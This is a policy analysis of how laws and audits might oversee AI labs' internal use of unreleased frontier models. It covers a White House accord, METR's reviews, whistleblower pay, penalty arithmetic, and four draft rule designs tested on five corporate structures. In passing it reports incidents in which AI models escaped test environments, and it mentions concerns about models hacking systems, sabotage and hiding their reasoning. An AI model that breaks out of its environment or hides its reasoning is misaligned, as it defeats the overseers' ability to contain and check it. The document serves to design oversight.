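The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, but some companies have already promised outside audits. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

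According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

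Under the accord, companies must monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This covers an unreleased model while the company trains it. But if "deployment" has its California meaning, the promise doesn't apply between the end of training and release, even if the company uses the finished model internally every day.

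The same sentence commits companies to ensuring that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and this part has no time limit. Mascellino connects it to a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got out of test environments. It would be odd if a promise that followed those incidents didn't apply to testing and internal use, so the wider reading is better. However, nobody can enforce the commitment.

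Even on that reading, a regulator would learn little. The auditor reports to the board committee on whether a company's controls work "as intended", and the company sets that standard itself. The accord's four layers don't mention affiliates, so it is also unclear whether a signature from xAI, which SpaceX owns, commits Tesla to anything.

A separate federal program lets developers share models with the government for security tests before public release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August on the secrecy around the government's rules. A voluntary test tied to release would still miss a model a company never plans to release.

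### What an outside reviewer can establish

The best evidence of what an outside checker can achieve comes from METR, which has reviewed several companies with their consent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, run from February 16 to March 16, of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. A drafter could require every auditor to make a similar statement, since it takes almost no effort and lets readers know whether they are missing something that matters.

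METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted text, dated February 11, of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. On March 3 the reviewers received a newer version, which they expected Anthropic to reflect in its public report later, so for a time they were reading a different version from the one the public had.

In METR's later study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A regulator that sees only what a company publishes would miss such evidence. This is a strong argument for giving auditors the underlying records and letting them tell the regulator when those records contradict the published summary.

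A favorable finding can also go out of date quickly. If an auditor finds a lab's model safe mostly because it isn't very capable, the finding may not apply to the model's successor, or even to the same model with better tools. Yearly audits are too infrequent to keep up with these changes. The FRONTIER Act's supplemental reports would be better, if the assessor keeps its access between reports and learns when a new model goes into use.

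Under the bill, assessors also judge whether safeguards are adequate, and they might not be able to tell. The regulations should let them say so and specify what happens then, such as tighter limits on what the model may access. Otherwise assessors will be under pressure to report that safeguards are adequate when that is only their best guess.

### Employees and contractors who report

An auditor may never learn about a model that a company leaves off its list, but the people who work with it know it exists. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must tell employees in safety roles about their rights, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Illinois has similar protections. An earlier version of SB 53 also protected contractors, but the legislature removed that protection, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That was a mistake for oversight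 of internal use, because a contractor who tests models or runs servers may be one of the few people to see an unreported model.

New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. The state's general labor law fills part of the gap by protecting employees, former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a serious danger to public safety. The FRONTIER Act has no such section either, although the June draft it grew out of would have banned retaliation against employees who report violations of federal AI law. The bill would preempt some state rules on what developers disclose, but probably not California's ban on retaliation.

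None of these laws provides for paying whistleblowers. The SEC gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. At those rates, a $1 million penalty in California would earn an employee $100,000 to $300,000, but the employee might be risking a career and shares worth far more. A $90 million penalty under the FRONTIER Act, for a summary 90 days late, would earn them $9 million to $27 million. Rewards of that size can attract weak or malicious claims, and the regulator would need staff to sort them. But someone who reports an unlisted model can name it, which makes the claim fairly easy to check.

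### What it costs to stay silent

Suppose a lab keeps a new model secret for a year and sends none of its four internal-use summaries. It expects to gain $50 million, because an honest summary would have led to questions and delayed its next model. The lab's corporate group has a worldwide turnover of $20 billion. The expected cost of not reporting is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

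California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so four missing summaries could cost a company $4 million. New York's maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, or $10 million for four. The FRONTIER Act counts each day as a new violation, so a single summary missing for a year could cost $365 million. In the EU, the fine for a provider of a general-purpose model can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act doesn't require quarterly summaries, so the EU row below assumes a comparable failure, such as withholding documents the Commission has demanded.

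| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected cost at 5% detection | Expected cost at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $4 million | $0.2 million | $2 million |
| New York | $10 million | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| FRONTIER Act | $365 million | $18.25 million | $182.5 million |
| EU AI Act, on group turnover | $600 million | $30 million | $300 million |

At a 5% chance of detection, Lab would profit from staying silent under all four laws. At 50%, it would profit only in California and New York, where it would come out ahead even if it were certain to get caught. Silence stops being profitable once the chance of detection passes about 14% under the FRONTIER Act and about 8% under the EU's rule. According to the California Assembly's analysis, amendments cut the state's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At the old maximum, four missing summaries would have cost Lab $40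 million, still less than its gain.

The calculation is crude because courts rarely impose the maximum, which makes silence cheaper, while a scandal could cost a company far more than any fine. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the daily penalty, which was already in the June draft, may be less strict than the state laws in one respect. Those laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day, so a state might charge several violations on the same day. But for a missing summary, a state would have to persuade a court that one absent document counts as dozens of violations.

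The EU figure also depends on whose turnover counts. If Lab earns $20 million and only its own turnover counts, 3% is $600,000, so the €15 million limit applies. A lab that uses its models only internally may have little turnover. A drafter could avoid this problem by basing the penalty on the group's AI spending, as some laws already do for the size threshold. At 3%, spending of $2 billion would mean a maximum penalty of $60 million.

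Tax law instead penalizes companies for failing to report. A US company that is at least 25% foreign-owned must report its dealings with related parties on Form 5472. If it doesn't file, it owes $25,000, plus another $25,000 for each 30-day period that it still hasn't filed, starting 90 days after the IRS sends a notice. For Form 5471, the penalty is $10,000 per foreign company per year, with up to $50,000 more after a notice. These amounts are trivial for a multinational, but the IRS doesn't have to prove that the missing form did any harm.

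The more powerful sanction is a longer time limit for assessing tax. The IRS normally has three years to assess more tax on a return. Under section 6501(c)(8) of the Internal Revenue Code, if a required form is missing, the three years don't start until the company provides it, so a company that never does can remain open to audit for that year indefinitely. The whole return can stay open, or only the related items if the company had a reasonable excuse.

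The federal government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, and the Supreme Court held in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) that the period runs from the violation, even if the government discovers it later. If the chance of discovering Lab's secret is 5% in any one year, the total chance is about 23% over five years and about 40% over ten. While a summary is missing, penalties accrue daily, so the government can still seek those for the most recent five years. But if Lab sends a summary that omits one model, it could argue that the omission was a single act and that the five years have passed.

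An AI law could adopt the tax rule by starting the time limit only when the company supplies the missing information. It should also let the regulator charge a fixed daily amount for a late or incomplete summary without going to court, as New York's office can for a missing ownership statement after notice and a hearing. The law should state that power explicitly to avoid a dispute like the one over the Form 5471 penalty. The IRS had billed for that penalty for decades before the Tax Court ruled in 2023, in *Farhy v. Commissioner*, that it had to sue to collect. An appeals court reversed the ruling a year later.

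## Testing rule designs on five company structures

A rule that looks complete can fail when a drafter applies it to a particular company. The four designs below range from California's current text to a rule with notices, a register and an audit. All four keep California's requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports.

Design A is the core of SB 53, shortened:

> A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. To *deploy* a frontier model is to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. A large frontier developer must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

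Design B keeps that text and settles who counts as a third party:

> *Control* means the power to direct a company's management and policies, through votes, contract or otherwise. An affiliate of the developer is not a third party, and its use of the developer's models counts as the developer's internal use.

Design C keeps the definition of control, drops the revenue test and treats the whole group as one developer:

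> A *developer* is a company together with all its affiliates, and their training counts as one total. If two groups share control of a company, it belongs to both, but each group is still an outsider to the other. A developer that trains or holds an unreleased frontier model must send the regulator a risk assessment before the model (1) has 500 users in the group, (2) has used 10^23 operations in running, excluding training, (3) can change production code or start a training run, or (4) goes beyond initial testing, if it outscores every publicly available model on a listed test of dangerous capabilities. The developer reports again every three months and whenever the model meets another of these conditions. It publishes a report when an outsider gets the model.

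Design D adds four provisions to design C:

> *Research.* The developer may skip the assessment for a model that people run only to learn about it, for up to 30 days and 10^22 operations, if it notifies the regulator at the start and the end. *Transfers.* The developer notifies the regulator before any other company, inside or outside the group, receives a frontier model's weights or buys a company that holds them. *Register.* The developer gives the regulator a current list of its frontier models, with the date internal use began and every company that holds or uses each one. *Audit.* Once a year, an outside auditor compares these filings with the developer's records and reports to the regulator.

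An illustrative calculation shows how long different uses would take to reach the computing limits. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so a model with 200 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10^11 operations per token. If 3,000 copies each handle 100 tokens a second, they reach 10^23 operations in about ten days. Forty engineers who each use a million tokens a day would take 17 years to reach the same total. The research limit of 10^22 operations would let 100 copies run at 100 tokens a second each for about 29 days.

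### Where published proposals fit

Design C's computing limit follows a suggestion by Kwon and Casper, who add that such a limit would restrict how long a model is exposed to security risks before its developer has to comply. The limit would also be new. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and a UK code, and found that all of them measure the computing used to train a model rather than to run it. The closest precedent is the EU's Code of Practice, under which a company may have to update its report on a model the Act already covers if the computing used to run it increases.

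Ansari also points to a weakness in designs C and D. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. A lab could train the smaller model, run it extensively and never have a "frontier model" under any of the four designs. A drafter could limit the computation used to run any general-purpose model, but would have to set the limit high enough to spare companies that run ordinary models at scale.

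Any computing limit also depends on what a company counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could hide much of their work if training totals omitted discarded branches and repeated computation. For the same reason, failed attempts should count when a company runs a model. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling how people run models already have a commercial technical basis, but only if the company running the model cooperates. With internal use, that is the company the regulator wants to check, which is a good reason to pair the limit with design D's audit.

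In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with a functional trigger, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required an assessment before a developer used a model for anything beyond training or reasonable evaluation. This is close to design D's combination of use triggers and a research exemption, but stricter, because 40 engineers writing code with the model would have triggered the assessment on the first day.

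*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) proposes another option, a relative test under which companies report on an internal system if it poses more risk than anything they have released. The system could be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained with a method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If a change undermines the company's earlier argument that the system is safe, the company would send an updated argument within 14 days. The proposal is written as guidance for existing laws, so a company could adopt it under design A or B by putting it in its framework.

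As an odd side effect, the proposal lets a company that has released a risky model use riskier models internally before it has to report. Design C avoids this by comparing a model with everything publicly available, which is also the standard Delaney and colleagues use to judge whether internal use is safe. But under design C, a rival's release could immediately bring Lab's model below the capability line, and the other three lines would then have to cover it.

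Two proposals use spending to decide which companies to cover. One, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), is a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and it counts internal use as deployment. It covers a developer that has trained a model using at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The developer would report every quarter on how far it has automated its AI research, including the share of computing used for autonomous work and the share of the output that people check, and would report any material change within four business days. Government examiners would test these claims, so the blueprint is closest to design D, but it has no rule for adding up the spending of sister companies.

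*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers a sample clause that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. Covered companies would report at regular intervals and before major decisions, whether or not they call the result a new model. That fits design C. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect attempts to split spending among subsidiaries to fail, because courts and regulators have legal tools for looking past corporate forms and the few frontier companies would be easy to spot. This is convincing for sister companies under one parent, but less so for a 49% owner, because most of those tools depend on showing control.

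### Five companies

Each lab in these examples is in California and has trained one unreleased model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Each lab runs 3,000 copies of its model for its own research, and the copies can start training runs.

1. **Wholly owned lab.** Parent earns $40 billion a year and owns all of Lab, which earns $20 million. Lab lets 5,000 employees of its sister company, Sister, log in to the model.
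2. **Lab with a 49% owner.** Customer, a cloud company that earns $80 billion, owns 49% of Lab, and 60 small investors own the rest. Lab earns $300 million, $240 million of it from Customer, and rents all its computing from Customer. Customer's staff log in to the model.
3. **Equal joint venture.** Lab is independent and earns $400 million. Lab and a drug company each own half of a venture that earns $150 million. The venture receives the weights, trains the model on chemistry with another 10^25 operations, and gives 200 scientists access.
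4. **Lab with no revenue.** Lab spends $3 billion a year, sells nothing and has 300 employees. Five investment funds each own a fifth of it and don't act together.
5. **Foreign sister.** Parent and Lab are as in the first example, but Lab sends the weights to a sister company abroad, where 2,000 employees use the model on the sister's own servers.

In the table, summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services, risk assessments go to the regulator, and public reports go on the developer's website. "Gap" marks what could still escape oversight.

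| Structure | A: current text | B: affiliates are internal | C: group as one developer | D: group rule with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned lab | Covers Lab as a large developer. Public report if Sister is a third party. **Gap:** Lab can argue that Sister's use is neither deployment nor internal use | Covers Lab. Summaries include Sister's use. **Gap:** no public report, and no summary without an assessment | Covers the group. Risk assessment before Lab's copies can start training runs, and another before the model has 500 users. **Gap:** nobody checks the group's figures | As C, plus register and audit. **Gap:** a model missing from the register and from the records the auditor sees |
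| Lab with a 49% owner | Covers Lab, as a large developer only if Customer controls it. Otherwise a basic public report. **Gap:** no framework or summaries | If Customer has control, summaries include its use. If not, as A. **Gap:** Lab can deny control | Covers Lab whoever controls it. Risk assessment, plus a public report if Customer is an outsider. **Gap:** what an outside Customer does with its access | As C, plus register and audit. **Gap:** as C |
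| Equal joint venture | Covers Lab, as a large developer only if the venture's revenue counts. No public report if the venture got the model mainly to develop it. **Gap:** the venture's use | As A, unless half the votes amount to control. **Gap:** the venture can pass the model to the drug company | Covers both groups. Risk assessment if the model crosses the capability line. **Gap:** each may leave the work to the other | As C, plus notice when either owner or the venture receives weights. **Gap:** as C |
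| Lab with no revenue | Covers Lab, but not as a large developer. Incident reports only. **Gap:** all routine internal use | As A. **Gap:** as A | Covers Lab. Risk assessment before the copies can start training runs. **Gap:** a model below 10^26 operations | As C, plus register and audit. **Gap:** as C |
| Foreign sister | Covers Lab. Public report if the sister is a third party. **Gap:** everything the sister does afterward | Covers Lab. Summaries include the sister's use. **Gap:** Lab may not know what the sister does | Covers the group. Risk assessment before the sister has 500 users. **Gap:** the evidence is abroad, and Parent could sell the sister | As C, plus notice before the weights leave and before a sale. **Gap:** copies the sister makes later |

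### The cells that decide the comparison

For the wholly owned lab, design B rules out the argument that Sister's use is neither deployment nor internal use. But under design B only the state is informed, while on the plainer reading of design A the public would get a report.

In a smaller group, design B can leave a gap that design A doesn't. It frees every frontier developer from publishing a report when an affiliate gets the model, but requires summaries only from large developers. If Parent and its companies earned $300 million instead of $40 billion, Lab would have to publish at least a basic report under design A when Sister got access, but wouldn't have to provide a report or a summary under design B. A drafter who adopts design B should require summaries from any frontier developer that shares a model with an affiliate.

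How the rules treat the 49% owner depends heavily on the definition of control. Customer casts a majority of the votes unless investors with at least 49 of the other 51 percentage points also vote, so it probably controls Lab in practice. Lab would probably still deny this to avoid having to produce the framework and summaries required of a large developer. Under design C, Lab has to assess its internal use either way, so the dispute affects only whether Customer's access also requires a public report.

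Lab meets the revenue test only if the joint venture counts as its affiliate, since Lab earns $400 million alone and $550 million with the venture. Design B's definition of control doesn't settle whether either owner controls a venture they split equally. Design C covers both owners, but the venture has only 200 users, so whether they must report depends mostly on the capability line. If the extra training makes the model better at dangerous chemistry than anything publicly available, the owners must report before the scientists use it. The clause should also require the owners to name one of them to file, while both remain responsible.

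Designs A and B differ most clearly from designs C and D in how they treat the lab with no revenue. Defining control can't make this lab file regular reports, because it has no affiliates and the revenue test still excuses it. The spending tests from ARI and from Ball and Ramakrishnan would also cover it.

With the foreign sister, when the regulator is notified matters more than which companies the rule covers. Design C makes Parent and Lab responsible for what the sister does, and the regulator has jurisdiction over both. But the sister could receive the weights months before it had 500 users, and the regulator might not learn about the copy until it reached that number. Design D requires notice before the weights leave California. Even so, an auditor would need the sister's cooperation to inspect its servers, and if Parent were foreign too, the regulator could penalize only Lab.

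Design C does worse than the current text on some of the legislature's criteria. SB 53 (ETO AGORA's copy) directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training or deployment whether they cover it. A revenue test does well on all three, at least for companies that publish accounts. Under design C, a company can predict from its training plans that the rule will cover it, but can't know whether a model will cross the capability line until it tests the model. Outsiders can't check the number of users or the computing total without an audit like design D's.

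### Testing for excess

A rule can also reach people who have no power over the model. Suppose a pension fund buys 10% of Lab's shares and gets no board seat, veto or access. None of the four designs gives the fund any duties, which is the right result. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, recommends a broader scope for export controls on frontier AI, with the whole network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors as the unit of regulation. That scope makes sense for tracing ownership, but if design C used it to define a developer, the definition would include the fund.

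A university partner is a harder case. Suppose Lab gives the weights of its unreleased model to 12 university researchers, who use an isolated network to study whether the model hides its reasoning. Designs A and B require no report, because the researchers are evaluating the model. Design C would require a risk assessment and quarterly reports from the university if the model crossed the capability line, because the university holds an unreleased frontier model. Some duty is reasonable, since weights stolen from the university could be used to do as much harm as weights stolen from Lab. But a full set of reports is too much for 12 people.

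Design D's research exemption helps for only 30 days, but the study might take a year. The register and audit would also apply, and an audit could cost more than the research. A better rule would let Lab list the university in its own register and have Lab's auditor check the university's security. The university would then file nothing itself as long as the network stays isolated.

Finally, suppose Parent owns a 15-employee company that runs its cafeterias. Designs A and B count the company's revenue but give it no duties. Under designs C and D, it is part of "the developer", so if Lab fails to file a report, the cafeteria company has broken the law too. Adding one sentence would fix this: "Only the parent, and affiliates that train, hold, run or direct the use of the model, owe these duties." Other affiliates would only have to supply figures.

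### How many filings?

Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US frontier developers at five to ten, so this estimate assumes eight. Six of them are large developers under SB 53. In a year, each of the six

- releases four models to outsiders and sends the weights of two unreleased ones to a sister company,
- publishes one updated framework and reports one incident,
- puts six unreleased models to work internally, each of which crosses one of design C's lines and later crosses another, and
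- runs ten experimental models that cross only the capability line and never leave research.

The other two developers have no revenue, releases or sister companies, but otherwise do the same. Design A's figure is based on the plainer reading, which counts a sister company as a third party.

| Filings in a year | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Framework and incident report | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
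| Quarterly summaries or reports | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Risk assessments when a model first crosses a line | 0 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Reports when it crosses another line | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Research notices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Transfer notices, register and audit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total for each of the six** | **12** | **10** | **32** | **46** |
| **Total for all eight** | **74** | **62** | **248** | **356** |

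Design D produces the most filings, 356 a year or about seven a week across the industry, but 180 of them are short notices or register updates. The other 176 are longer documents, compared with 248 under design C, because the research exemption replaces ten risk assessments per company with 20 brief notices. On the same assumptions, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require at least 16 filings a year from or about each very large developer, including two reports by the developer's licensed assessor.

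The estimate for design D depends heavily on how many experimental models a company runs. With 100 a year instead of ten, each company would send 200 research notices. A drafter could instead require a monthly list from each company of experiments started and finished. This would cap research notices at 12 per company and reduce the industry total to 292, but the regulator might learn of an experiment only after it had ended.
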